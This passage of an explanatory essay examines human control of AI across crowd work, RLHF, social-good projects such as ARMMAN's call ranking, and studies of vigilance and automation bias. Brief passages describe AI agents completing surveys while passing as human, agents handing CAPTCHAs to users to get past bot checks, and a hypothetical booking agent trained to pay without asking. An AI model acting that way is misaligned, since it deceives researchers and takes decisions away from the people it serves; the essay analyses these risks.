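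Libuše Vepřek, an anthropologist and computer scientist who was also the lead author of the ethical review proposal, spent several years studying Foldit and Stall Catchers. Chapter 4 of Vepřek's *At the Edge of AI* (2024), "Envisioning and Designing the Future", is about the imagined futures behind these systems, in which people stay in the loop. A clear example is the "alternative vision of the future" that Michelucci described to Turk, in which people and machines become steadily more integrated while people keep control of the goals.

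Vepřek finds that the relations between people and technology in these projects depart from what their designers imagined, changing with the technology and with what developers and participants want and do. Her article *Intraversionen von Mensch KI Relationen* argues that "human in the loop" is too static a description because tasks and agency keep moving between people and machines. This is a serious problem for an argument that bases safety on people's place in the system, since developers can change that place in the next version of the software.

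## What happens to human computation when machines can do its tasks?

The hope that people would keep control because machines needed them was likely to weaken as machines improved. Language models now summarise articles, label text and describe pictures, which is much of what paid crowds used to do. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio, 2025) examines whether this has affected human computation research by reviewing all 250 papers that the field's main conference published from 2013 to 2024.

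### A field changes its subject

Oppenlaender and colleagues based their review on titles and abstracts. They used software to turn each title into a list of numbers, so that titles with similar meanings had similar numbers. They then averaged the lists for each year, and the distance between two years' averages measures how far the conference's topics shifted. They also counted which words appeared together and compared the conference with six related ones.

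Early papers were largely about getting good work out of crowds, including how to design tasks, what to pay and how to catch careless answers. From about 2018, more papers dealt with bias, explanations, trust in AI, and decisions that people and AI make together. The word pair "task" and "worker" disappeared in 2021, and "crowd" and "worker" in 2023, while pairs such as "human" and "AI" replaced them. ChatGPT can't have started the change, because it appeared only in late 2022.

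Oppenlaender and colleagues do not call this a paradigm shift. They use the term as the historian of science Thomas Kuhn did, for what happens when the failures of a shared research framework cause a crisis and a very different framework replaces it. Such a shift should appear as a sudden jump on the map, but the conference drifted gradually. Researchers also still apply old methods, such as dividing a job into steps, to new combinations of people and AI. The review suggests that the field may be entering Kuhn's crisis stage, because researchers now question whether it needs human input at all.

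That reading seems fair, but the data are thin. The conference published only about 21 papers a year, and nobody has established how big a jump would count as a paradigm shift. A researcher who replaced a crowd with a language model but kept the same topic might not move on the map. The method also measures only what academics write about, so it could miss companies buying more human labels while academics lose interest in them.

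### When the crowd uses a language model

In 2018, researchers suspected that bots were answering their tasks on Mechanical Turk. A later investigation concluded that the answers probably came from people submitting work through server farms. Since then, people submitting a machine's answers as their own have become a more serious problem.

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports a 2023 study that asked 161 people on Prolific, a platform for recruiting paid research participants, to summarise scientific abstracts. A classifier trained on summaries by ChatGPT and GPT-4, and on summaries people had written before such models existed, estimated that between 33% and 35% of the new summaries were machine-written, depending on the method of estimation. It flagged 55% of the summaries from people who had pasted text, compared with 9% of the rest, which suggests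 that it was detecting real use of language models.

A second experiment, with 720 people, tested ways to prevent this. Estimated language model use was 27.6% with no restrictions. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers told people directly not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying. Asking people to use their own words made no clear difference. Self-reports were of little help, because only 11 of the 31 people identified by the most reliable signs admitted using a model.

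These figures are out of date. Models can now read images, which weakens the most successful countermeasure, and AI agents can open a survey, read the instructions and complete it alone. The rate for other tasks may also have been lower at the time, because summarising was an especially tempting task to hand over.

More recent figures show how difficult the problem has become to measure. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, report that 45% of participants in one of their pilot studies copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some were probably just translating the question or writing the answer elsewhere. For the main study, Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting and added several checks, which gave much lower numbers:

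| Check | Share of participants caught |
|---|---|
| Failed to get past a CAPTCHA | 0.2% |
| Repeated a word from hidden text that only software could read | 1.6% |
| Got a low score from software that looks for bot-like behaviour | 2.7% |
| Tried to copy or paste | 4.7% |

The checks mostly caught different people. Of the 16 participants who repeated the hidden word, only two were also flagged by a low score for bot-like behaviour. A few others gave identical nonsensical answers and still passed every check. Rilla and colleagues offer these numbers as an illustration, not an estimate of how common the practice is. The true share could be much higher than any of them.

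Some agents hand control back to their user when they meet a CAPTCHA. This is human computation in von Ahn's original sense, since a person does the step that the machine can't, but here the person helps the machine pass as human.

### What a borrowed answer does to a vote

If 25 workers are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right about 98% of the time. In a second hypothetical case, eight of the 25, roughly the share in the 2023 study, paste in answers from the same language model, which is right 80% of the time.

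Those eight workers have become more accurate, but the majority is now right only about 88% of the time. When the model is wrong, all eight give the same wrong answer, and at least 13 of the other 17 workers must be right to outvote them.

The usual defences can make this worse. The eight workers will do better than the others on questions with known answers, so weighting votes by skill will give them more influence. Scoring workers by how often they agree may also favour them, because they always agree with each other. If the organisers knew which answers came from the model, they could count all eight as one vote.

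How much this matters depends on what the answers are for. The machine-written summaries in the 2023 study kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the human ones, so someone who only wanted informative summaries might have been happy with them. But they also resembled each other more, which is a serious fault if the aim is to learn how people differ. The problem is worse still when a person's job is to check an AI system. If they paste the question into another model and return its answer, the check is recorded as human although no person has judged the system's output.

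### Stall Catchers lets the machines in

The organisers of Stall Catchers, a game in which volunteers look for blocked blood vessels in mouse brains, also mixed human and machine answers, but did so openly. They first tested whether software could do the job alone. *Exploring CrowdBots* (Michelucci, Onac et al., 2022) describes a competition in which more than 900 people used the crowd's past answers to train 55 machine-learning models. None was good enough to replace the crowd, which found over 99% of stalled vessels and correctly identified over 95% of flowing ones. But the models were about as good as individual volunteers, so the organisers let some of them play alongside the volunteers.

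The first bot, GAIA, joined a 24-hour event in April 2021. It judged about two clips a minute without a break and came fourth on the leaderboard, behind three human players. That October, GAIA and two other bots worked through an entire set of clips that people had already analysed. Mixed groups of people and bots reproduced the earlier human results at least as well as new all-human groups did.

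The bots had learned from the crowd's answers, so agreeing with an earlier crowd is a fairly easy test, and comparing them with experts is a better one. In Michelucci's *AI Readiness Supplement* (2022), a set of slides for the US National Institutes of Health, mixed groups of people and bots predict the experts' answers best. This is plausible because people and bots are likely to make different mistakes.

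By 2026, machines regularly did part of the work. *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research* (2026), a workshop report from June, describes AI models that prepare and filter the images while players make the finer judgements. Experts still do the last step, and the crowd cuts the number of vessels they have to examine by a factor of 20, according to *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022).

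Michelucci and colleagues describe mixed crowds as an intermediate step "toward fully automated solutions". So the people who run the project, who brought in the bots, also anticipated a time when the volunteers might not be needed. This was reasonable for a medical project, since faster analysis might lead to a treatment sooner, but it shows that the volunteers' usefulness did little to protect their role.

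Honesty with volunteers also becomes more important as machines improve. SciStarter's *Help scientists analyze movies from the brain affected with Alzheimer's*, an undated appeal on a website that lists citizen science projects, tells potential players that even the most powerful computers are not yet accurate enough. The workshop report also describes the finer judgements as still hard for machines. But the competition models date from early 2021 at the latest, and machine vision has improved a lot since then. If a current model could match the crowd, people who play because they believe they are needed would deserve to know.

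### Foldit after AlphaFold

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, took over much of the task that first made Foldit famous. It predicts a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids, usually far faster than players could. Foldit's developers responded by giving players new problems and, by January 2023, an AlphaFold prediction tool inside the game.

One of the new jobs is repairing mistakes in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined protein structures. AlphaFold and similar systems learned from this archive, so players now help to correct the data these systems depend on. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025) reports on the first 58 repair puzzles. Researchers chose most of the structures by hand for their poor quality. Players had a week for each puzzle and submitted about 80,000 solutions on average. Software then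 narrowed these down to about 100, refined them and picked a winner.

The archive already had an automatic repair service, PDB-REDO, so the study tested whether players could add anything to it. In 43 of the 58 cases, the service produced a better overall structure when it started from the players' version instead of the original. The gains were mainly in chemical plausibility, such as fewer overlapping atoms. The fit to the experimental data changed significantly in only eight cases, improving in four and worsening in four. The test did not compare players with a current AI system, so it is stronger evidence that players can improve on an older automatic method than that only people could do the job.

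Some of the winning players used only scripts and automated tools. They still chose and combined the tools, but another program could perhaps learn to do that too. As of October 2025, the puzzles were continuing, and PDB-REDO was collecting new results from Foldit every week. PDB-REDO's software determines whether to use a player's structure, and it used one in 42 of the 58 test cases.

In both Foldit and Stall Catchers, people moved to harder or narrower work as machines took over the rest. Chapter 6 of Vepřek's *At the Edge of AI* calls such changes "intraversions", an idea that fits the evidence better than machines simply replacing people. But the power to decide who does what is shared much less evenly than the tasks. Foldit's players have more say than those of Stall Catchers, where the organisers decided when bots would join and what they would do.

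### Teaching a model what people prefer

Human computation also plays a large role in making the language models that may now replace it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and developers use their choices to change how the model behaves. Oppenlaender and colleagues count this method among the ways that paid crowd work helped language models to flourish.

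The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the best one using written guidelines. This fits Law and von Ahn's definition of human computation quite well, since people follow instructions to turn an input into an output.

Second, developers train another model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and a common formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

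P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points makes it 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the choices people made as closely as possible.

Third, the original model produces many new answers and the reward model scores them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. Nobody needs to look at most of these answers, because the reward model scores them in place of the people who made the comparisons.

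### From approving an action to shaping a habit

Suppose a company is training the agent that books the trip to Lisbon. A rater compares two records of the same task. In one, the agent finds a non-refundable flight and asks before paying, while in the other it pays at once and reports that everything is done. If raters prefer the first record 73% of the time, asking scores one point higher, and training makes the agent more likely to ask. But if raters are working quickly and prefer the record with fewer interruptions, the agent learns to pay without asking.

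Human control has moved from when the agent acts to when it is trained, months before the traveller uses it. The raters' judgement may still affect whether she gets a chance to object, but none of them can see her booking or stop it.

A person can approve only so many actions in a day, but a trained habit affects every action the agent takes, including those it takes while everyone is asleep. Control over limits has the same advantage. However, a spending cap in the payment software blocks every purchase above it, while training only makes unwanted purchases less likely. It is safer to use both, and to rely on the cap for anything that would do serious harm.

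The reward model can also be wrong about cases that raters never saw. If it gives a high score to something people would dislike, training will push the agent towards it, just as Foldit's best players would find the wrong shape if the scoring formula favoured it. Raters can do little about this. They don't write the guidelines or decide when the model is ready for release, and they can't take back their choices if they later object to its use. The company has most of the control, since it decides whom to ask and how to use the answers.

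### How far has AI feedback replaced people?

Developers can also have an AI model make the comparisons. In 2022, Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method in which a model evaluates answers against a written list of principles. In the original version, AI feedback replaced human ratings of whether answers were harmful, but people still judged which answers were helpful. Much of the human work moved from making thousands of comparisons to writing the principles and checking the results.

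It is hard to say how far this replacement had gone by 2026, and the evidence comes largely from people with an interest in the answer. Prolific (2026) advertised a class in June on collecting live human feedback to train and evaluate AI models, so it evidently expected to find buyers. Turkopticon, which campaigns for data workers, says in its 2025 account that people across the world still do hidden work to build, maintain and moderate AI. Neither reports how much human feedback developers use compared with AI feedback.

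Oppenlaender and colleagues add that companies increasingly get data from their own customers, often for free. OpenAI, for example, uses conversations and feedback from users to train later chatbots. Human feedback can therefore remain important even if paid raters lose work. It is safest to conclude only that AI has replaced part of the raters' job, without assuming that people still make most of the comparisons or that they have stopped making them.

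Replacing human feedback with AI feedback does not always reduce human control. If the company publishes the list of principles that guides the AI, outsiders can read and criticise it more easily than thousands of separate human judgements. And if raters secretly use language models, some supposedly human feedback is already AI feedback, without any principles that the developer chose. Using AI feedback openly, with regular human checks, could be easier to control than this hidden use. However, it gives more power to the few people who write the principles.

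### Influence when nobody needs you

Whether a blood vessel is blocked does not depend on what anyone thinks. If software can answer that question more accurately than volunteers, there is little reason to keep asking them, except perhaps to check the software or because they enjoy the game. But a prediction about what people want is right only if it matches what they actually want, so people remain the standard for such questions however well a machine predicts their preferences.

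Being the standard still gives people little power. A company could ask a small group, train a model to imitate their answers and never ask again. It could also ask millions of people and ignore the answers that hurt its profits.

People can have more power than this without being needed. A surgeon is physically able to remove an appendix without the patient's agreement, but the law ordinarily requires that agreement, so the patient has a right to refuse. Contributors to human computation could have similar rights, such as a vote on new uses of their work or seats on a board that can delay a release. The volunteers on the ethics panel that Vepřek, Seymour and Michelucci proposed would have had a modest version of these rights.

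People can win rights more easily when they can threaten to stop work. Most crowd workers never had much of this bargaining power, so they lose less than the safety argument implied when a machine can do their tasks. Experienced volunteers have more to lose. People can keep their influence after their work is no longer needed, but they probably won't unless someone secures it in rules while they still have some bargaining power.

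Oppenlaender and colleagues suggest that human work may need to move from producing data to verification and oversight. That would give people more power than labelling pictures did, as long as they can notice a machine's mistakes and have the authority to act on them.

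## What can AI for social good add to human control?

People who contribute to a system rarely get a say in its purpose. AI for social good starts with the purpose, since its projects aim at a public benefit such as preventing disease or protecting wildlife. But a good purpose does not mean that anyone can correct the system when it goes wrong. IBM built software to support cancer treatment but trained it on synthetic data and US medical protocols, and it suggested wrong treatments. Patients were safer because doctors could reject its advice.

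### Seven factors and ten guidelines

That case comes from Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *How to Design AI for Social Good*. They define the field as AI that prevents, reduces or solves problems harming human life or the natural world, or that enables socially preferable or environmentally sustainable developments. From a review of 27 projects, they drew seven factors for designers to consider:

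- Test the most important requirements in small steps, from the laboratory outwards.
- Stop people from manipulating the data behind a prediction.
- Fit interventions to the people who receive them, who may ignore or modify them.
- Explain results in terms that suit the audience, and make the system's purpose known.
- Respect privacy and consent.
- Remove irrelevant data that could make decisions unfair.
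- Leave people free to decide what things mean.

Developers can keep control over a system by testing it in small steps, widening its use only after narrower tests, and staying ready to stop it. For example, the developers of software that plans patrols against poachers learned from field tests that they had wrongly assumed fairly flat land.

The right to ignore or modify an intervention gives users control over individual actions. One program reminds people with cognitive disabilities to take their medicine, and anyone who declines a reminder gets it again later. The patrol software was less flexible because it could not suggest an alternative route, so an officer who met an obstacle had to abandon the program to go another way.

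Consent lets people refuse before a system uses their data. In 2017, the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that a London hospital trust had broken data protection law by giving patients' details to Google DeepMind to test a system for diagnosing kidney injury. Although the purpose was good, nobody had adequately told the patients that their details would be used in this way.

The factors can conflict. Hiding how a prediction works makes it harder to manipulate, but also makes mistakes harder to spot and override. Floridi and colleagues recognise this and want designers to balance the factors case by case. They leave open who should be entitled to take part in that decision, and the answer matters a great deal for control over goals.

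*AI for social good* (Tomašev, Cornebise and colleagues, 2020) offers ten guidelines, which came out of a seminar for AI researchers and experts from the fields where AI might help. Several support human control. Projects should have clear goals and a measure of success, use simple, interpretable solutions where possible, and undergo ethical and human rights review at every stage. But most of the guidelines are about how researchers and charities can work well together, so a charity could follow nearly all of them and still give the people it serves little say.

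### Choosing which mothers to call

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends weekly recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to keep listening, but they have time to call only a small share. ARMMAN and Google Research in India therefore developed software that ranks the women for calls.

The software counts a woman as engaged if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds in a week. It uses past records to estimate how likely she is to be engaged the following week, with and without a call. Suppose a call would raise Asha's chance from 20% to 50%, and Meena's from 60% to 65%. Over that one week, a call adds 30 percentage points for Asha and five for Meena, so Asha comes first.

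The actual ranking also takes later weeks into account, through a score called the Whittle index. The index is based on a hypothetical bonus that the planner receives for not calling a woman. Her index is the smallest bonus that makes calling and not calling equally attractive, so a high index means a call is very valuable. Later weeks matter because some women who miss messages soon return by themselves, while others may leave for good. In simulations of such a mixture, a rule based only on the week ahead did worse than choosing women at random.

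In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) tested the software on 23,003 women over seven weeks. They randomly divided the women into three groups of almost equal size. All the women received the recorded messages and could request a call. One group got nothing more. In each of the other two, ARMMAN phoned about 225 women a week, choosing them by the software's ranking in one group and by date of enrolment in the other. The callers did not know which group each woman was in.

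Each week, the researchers measured how far the number of engaged women had fallen since the start. These weekly figures added up to 1,944 in the group without extra calls.

| How ARMMAN chose the women | Drops prevented, compared with no extra calls | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's ranking | 622 | 32.0% | 0.044 |
| Date of enrolment | 101 | 5.2% | 0.740 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the calls had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The result for the ranked calls is just under that threshold. But the fairest test of the algorithm compares its ranked calls with the same number of calls made in order of enrolment. The ranked calls led to 28.3% fewer drops in that comparison, with a p-value of 0.098, so the evidence for the ranking itself is promising but weaker than a reader might assume from the headline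 figure.

*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of the five-year project, reports that ARMMAN began using the system in April 2022 and that the system has served more than 350,000 mothers. It also describes a trial of a newer version with 9,000 women. This version is trained to make better choices about whom to call rather than more accurate predictions. Compared with no calls, it cut engagement drops by 31%, while a version trained to predict first cut them by 10%.

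### Did the calls improve health?

Listening to a message is only useful if it helps the mother or baby. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) looked for such benefits in a trial with 34,453 women, some of whom later answered a 23-question survey. In the first two of its three cohorts, 30.6% of the women who had received calls were still taking calcium after delivery, compared with 24.4% of similar women who had not (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098). The third cohort showed no significant difference.

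The only other p-value below 0.05 was for the baby's birth weight. Dasgupta and colleagues treat this result as a sign of better knowledge, but about 99% of both groups said they knew the weight, and answers of 2.5 or more, presumably in kilograms, scored higher. With 23 questions, we would expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. The survey also compared women who had answered a health worker's call with women whom nobody had tried to call, and people who answer the phone may differ in other ways. So there is reasonable evidence that the calls keep women listening, but only weak evidence so far that they change what women do.

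### What the mothers control

Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues (2023), in *Public Health Calls for/with AI*, observed a calling programme in Mumbai in 2022. They disguise the organisations' names, but the details and some of the researchers' employers match ARMMAN and Google. On that reading, the decisions divided like this:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| What counts as engagement | ARMMAN |
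| Which women to call that week | The software, within the number of calls ARMMAN could staff |
| Who calls each woman | An ARMMAN programme officer |
| How to counsel her | The health worker |
| Whether to stay in the programme | The woman |

Verma and colleagues write that the software distributes the list to health workers automatically. If so, there may no longer be anyone who looks over the whole list before the calls begin.

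A mother consents in writing when she joins and can decide to stop. A monthly text tells her how to leave, which matters especially after a miscarriage or the death of a child. She can also request a call, so whether she gets one does not depend entirely on her rank. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) describes further protections for her: ARMMAN owns the data, the AI models receive no information that identifies her, and Google may not use the dataset commercially.

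She has much less control over the goal. The software favours women a call is likely to bring back. In the first week of the trial, it chose women from only four of the 40 clusters it had sorted them into, whereas calling in order of enrolment reached 20. This increases listening overall, but a woman who is unlikely to respond gets a low rank even if she and her baby are in the greatest danger. Someone could reasonably prefer to give her some of the calls. Mate and colleagues collected no feedback from the women in their trial, and Ismail and colleagues studied the callers, staff and developers, so neither study shows which rule mothers would choose.

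### Volunteers who judged abuse

Human rights projects have used volunteers as well as AI. In the Troll Patrol project, which Tomašev and colleagues describe, Amnesty International and the company Element AI recruited more than 6,500 volunteers to sort 288,000 tweets sent to 778 women politicians and journalists in 2017. From the volunteers' answers, the team estimated that the women had received 1.1 million toxic tweets that year, and that black women were 84% more likely than white women to experience abuse.

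The team then tested whether a model could detect abusive tweets by itself. They concluded that it might help trained moderators but was not ready for use without human supervision. Today's models might do better, but testing the model before deciding how much freedom to give it is a good example of control over limits. The volunteers supplied the judgements that made the study possible, but as in citizen science, supplying judgements is different from governing the project.

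AI might also help people correct a project that affects them. Shaqodoon, an organisation in Somalia, collects voice recordings of citizens' views on local infrastructure, because an estimated 65% of the population cannot read or write. Shaqodoon wanted software to find the complaints in these recordings. It had hoped for up to 80,000 recordings for training, but only 72 had good labels in a usable form, which was too few to build the system.

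### Who defines the good?

Ben Green, in *"Good" Isn't Good Enough*, argues that computer scientists rely on vague notions of what is good and rarely consider what kind of social change their algorithms produce. He compares their approach to a "greedy algorithm", which always takes the step that looks best at the moment and may miss a better result further on. One might ask whether improving ARMMAN's ranking distracts from the shortage of health workers. That is a fair question, but ARMMAN had tried text messages first and chose live calls even though they were the most expensive option, so there is little sign that it used AI to avoid paying for people.

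The objection is much stronger for policing. VentureBeat's *No, AI is not for social good* (2019) describes a University of Southern California centre for tackling social problems with AI. One of its projects tried to identify which crimes in Los Angeles were gang-related, and Green criticised it for ignoring the racial side of the issue. Police might see better gang identification as an obvious good, but a young man whom the software wrongly connects with a gang would not, and he cannot opt out as a mother in ARMMAN's programme can.

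VentureBeat also complains that Facebook, Google and Microsoft advertise work on health or energy as "good" without justifying the label. Companies and other funders have a lot of influence because they can choose which problems get money. Engineers then choose a measure that software can improve. In the AI Now Institute's *AI for Good* (2026), Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, argues that the "AI for good" framing treats complex political issues as technical ones and can make weak evidence and exploitative practices look respectable.

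The definition from Floridi and colleagues does not settle such disputes, since people can disagree about which developments are "socially preferable". They acknowledge that sorting projects into good and not good is reductive and subjective. This vagueness does little harm when nearly everyone affected wants the same thing, such as healthy mothers and babies, but it is dangerous when they want different things and only some of them take part in the decisions.

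### How much say do participants get?

Participatory design is the usual reply to this criticism. It grew out of movements for workplace democracy, and its supporters see the design of technology as a question of power. They therefore believe that the people who will live with a system should help design it, ideally starting with the choice of which problem to solve.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) maps 131 participatory AI projects. People most often took part in formulating the problem, evaluating the system or governing it, and less often in developing or training the model. This is encouraging because people have the best chance to influence the goal when the problem is being formulated. But the map includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so it cannot show how common participation is in AI generally. Influence by "frontline practitioners"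 also counts, so ARMMAN's programme might qualify through its field staff, even if no mother had ever helped to set its goals.

Closer studies are less encouraging. *The Right to AI* (2025) examined nine projects and found that many shared knowledge more than power. *Participatory AI* (2025), which looks at several cases from a Scandinavian perspective, reports that researchers alone chose the technical methods in a manufacturing project. In a farming project, farmers gave their data to a start-up but did not own it, and larger farms gained most. Gains that depended on a single project or a company's goodwill were fragile.

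It is sensible to leave some technical choices to engineers, such as the clustering method, which few mothers would want to choose. But technical choices can also include decisions about goals. The ranking rule does, and people can discuss it without any mathematics. They need to do so early because, according to *The urban right to AI* (2026), people tend to find participation tokenistic when it starts after others have fixed the objectives and the data. Many projects also need to pay for training, translation and participants' time.

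Recording what each contribution changed is one way to tell whether participants had real influence or were only consulted. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger for this, with entries ranging from workshop discussions to reports of harm once a system is in use. If mothers asked ARMMAN to reserve some calls for the women at greatest medical risk, the ledger could show whether the ranking rule had changed as a result. *The urban right to AI* goes further and proposes enforceable rights to take part, so that people's influence would not depend on being invited.

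## How well do people supervise automated systems?

Somebody has to notice and correct an automated system's mistakes, no matter who chooses its goals. Companies often give that job to the people whose work the system has taken over. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained that they may struggle because automation removes the easy parts of a job and the everyday practice that would prepare someone for the rare, difficult parts that remain.

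### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial control rooms, where computers run a process and an operator watches for trouble. Designers may automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but the designers' own errors can be a major source of problems. They also still leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of duties with little support for carrying them out.

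The hardest duty is taking over in an emergency. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots, overcorrects and makes the process oscillate. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time only watching may handle the plant like a beginner, at a time when something has gone wrong and she needs more skill than usual.

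A supervisor also needs up-to-date knowledge of what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in at once must act on very little information. Bainbridge also worried that the supervisors of her day relied on skills from years of manual work that their successors would never have done.

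Bainbridge called checking a computer's decisions "an impossible task". A company usually installs a computer because it decides faster or better than the staff do, so the operator can't follow the calculations as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the task because human judgement was not good enough, it is now relying on the same judgement to check the machine.

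At one plant, the operators reportedly ran the process by hand at night unless managers stayed to stop them. The managers presumably saw this as disobedience, but it would also have kept the operators in practice.

### Watching for something rare

Bainbridge based her pessimism about monitoring on experiments that Norman Mackworth had begun in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could keep watch. Shalev describes the test in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank white face, one step every second, and reported each time it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every 100 moves.

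According to the US National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour of a two-hour session, then more slowly. A half-hour break fully restored performance. In one version, volunteers improved sharply after a telephone message an hour into the session encouraged them to try harder. In another, Mackworth told them to be especially alert because an aircraft was entering a danger zone, but this made no difference. Knowing that a task matters is apparently not enough to keep people attentive.

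Supervising a car has a similar effect. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people watched for hazards in a simulated self-driving car for 40 minutes. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly, and they found the job demanding and stressful. Rice University (2019) describes a follow-up in which 60 licensed drivers were told to watch the road without touching the wheel or pedals. Even in the first ten minutes, they caught at best about 88% of the hazards (Rice Magazine), and their performance fell by as much as 21% by the end of 40 minutes (Auto Dealer Today, *Study*, 2019). People may take more care in a real car, where a mistake could kill them, but hazards that the automation misses are probably rarer there.

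Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of research in *The vigilance decrement* and explain that such a decline may occur because watchers become worse at telling a real signal from an ordinary event, more reluctant to report a signal, or both. Reluctance can be sensible in a job where most suspicions turn out to be wrong.

### One mistake in a thousand

Suppose a council uses software to decide claims for housing benefit, and the software makes one mistake in every 1,000 decisions. A reviewer reads them all. She catches 60% of the mistakes and wrongly flags 2% of the correct decisions. In 100,000 decisions:

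- The software makes 100 mistakes, of which she flags 60 and misses 40.
- It gets 99,900 decisions right, and she flags 1,998 of them.
- She therefore raises 2,058 flags, of which 60, or about 3%, are real mistakes.

When only one decision in 1,000 is a mistake, a reviewer who wrongly flags just 2% of the correct ones will still raise mostly false alarms. If she reads 200 decisions a day, she raises about four flags a day and catches a real mistake roughly once every eight working days. Somebody has to spend time checking each false alarm.

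She may well conclude that the software is nearly always right and start flagging only the cases she feels surest about. Suppose she now wrongly flags 0.5% of the correct decisions. If she is no better than before at telling correct decisions from mistakes, the standard model of signal detection implies that she will catch only about 39% of the mistakes.

| Per 100,000 decisions | At first | After she becomes more cautious |
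|---|---|---|
| Mistakes she catches | 60 | 39 |
| Mistakes she misses | 40 | 61 |
| Correct decisions she flags | 1,998 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are real mistakes | 3% | 7% |

Her manager might see this as progress, because the number of flags has dropped by about three-quarters and a larger share of them are right. The extra missed mistakes don't appear in any report unless somebody finds them another way. Network security analysts face much the same problem, since most of the alerts they investigate are false alarms, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*.

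The number of mistakes also depends on what happens after a reviewer flags a decision. If each flag goes to a colleague who always reaches the right answer, the original reviewer cuts mistakes from 100 to 40. But if her flag simply reverses the decision, she corrects 60 mistakes and creates 1,998 new ones. The council then makes 2,038 mistakes, about 20 times as many as the software would make alone. This would be worthwhile only if each mistake she prevented did more than 33 times as much harm as each one she caused. That is unlikely for housing benefit, but it could be true where a reviewer can delay a train to prevent a crash.

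### Do people lose their skills?

Emergencies in industrial plants are too rare to show easily whether operators have lost their skills. Colonoscopies are common, and some doctors now perform them with AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Researchers can therefore compare how well these doctors work unaided before and after they get used to the AI.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in an observational study at several centres. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, this share fell from 28.4% before the doctors had used AI to 22.4% afterwards, the HMP Global Learning Network reports. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But other things, such as the doctors' workload, may have changed between the two periods,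 and Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that AI "might" have this effect.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, planned their comparison in advance. Thirteen doctors in Norway worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and performed 5,013 colonoscopies in all. The researchers measured how often each group found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

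| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. An editorial on another colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls that study's result reassuring.

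The Norwegian trial makes a large loss of skill less likely, but a moderate one remains possible. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the roughly two-year trial, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Doctors in both groups kept steering the instrument and looking at the images while the AI was on. Bainbridge's operators, who might do nothing by hand for months, would have much more opportunity to lose their skills.

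### Following wrong advice

Experimental evidence is stronger for automation bias than for skill loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale for breast imaging. The researchers supplied a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

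| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group followed bad advice often enough to get more than half of those mammograms wrong. The gap between the columns somewhat overstates the harm, because it also includes the benefit of good advice. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases, but people who used a more reliable one would have even less reason to question it.

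*From model failure to system harm* reports a larger experiment in which 457 clinicians made diagnoses, some with help from an AI that made systematic errors. This AI reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them explanations on the images did not significantly protect them. A randomised study of physicians using a language model also found automation bias, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*.

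### Are people and AI better together?

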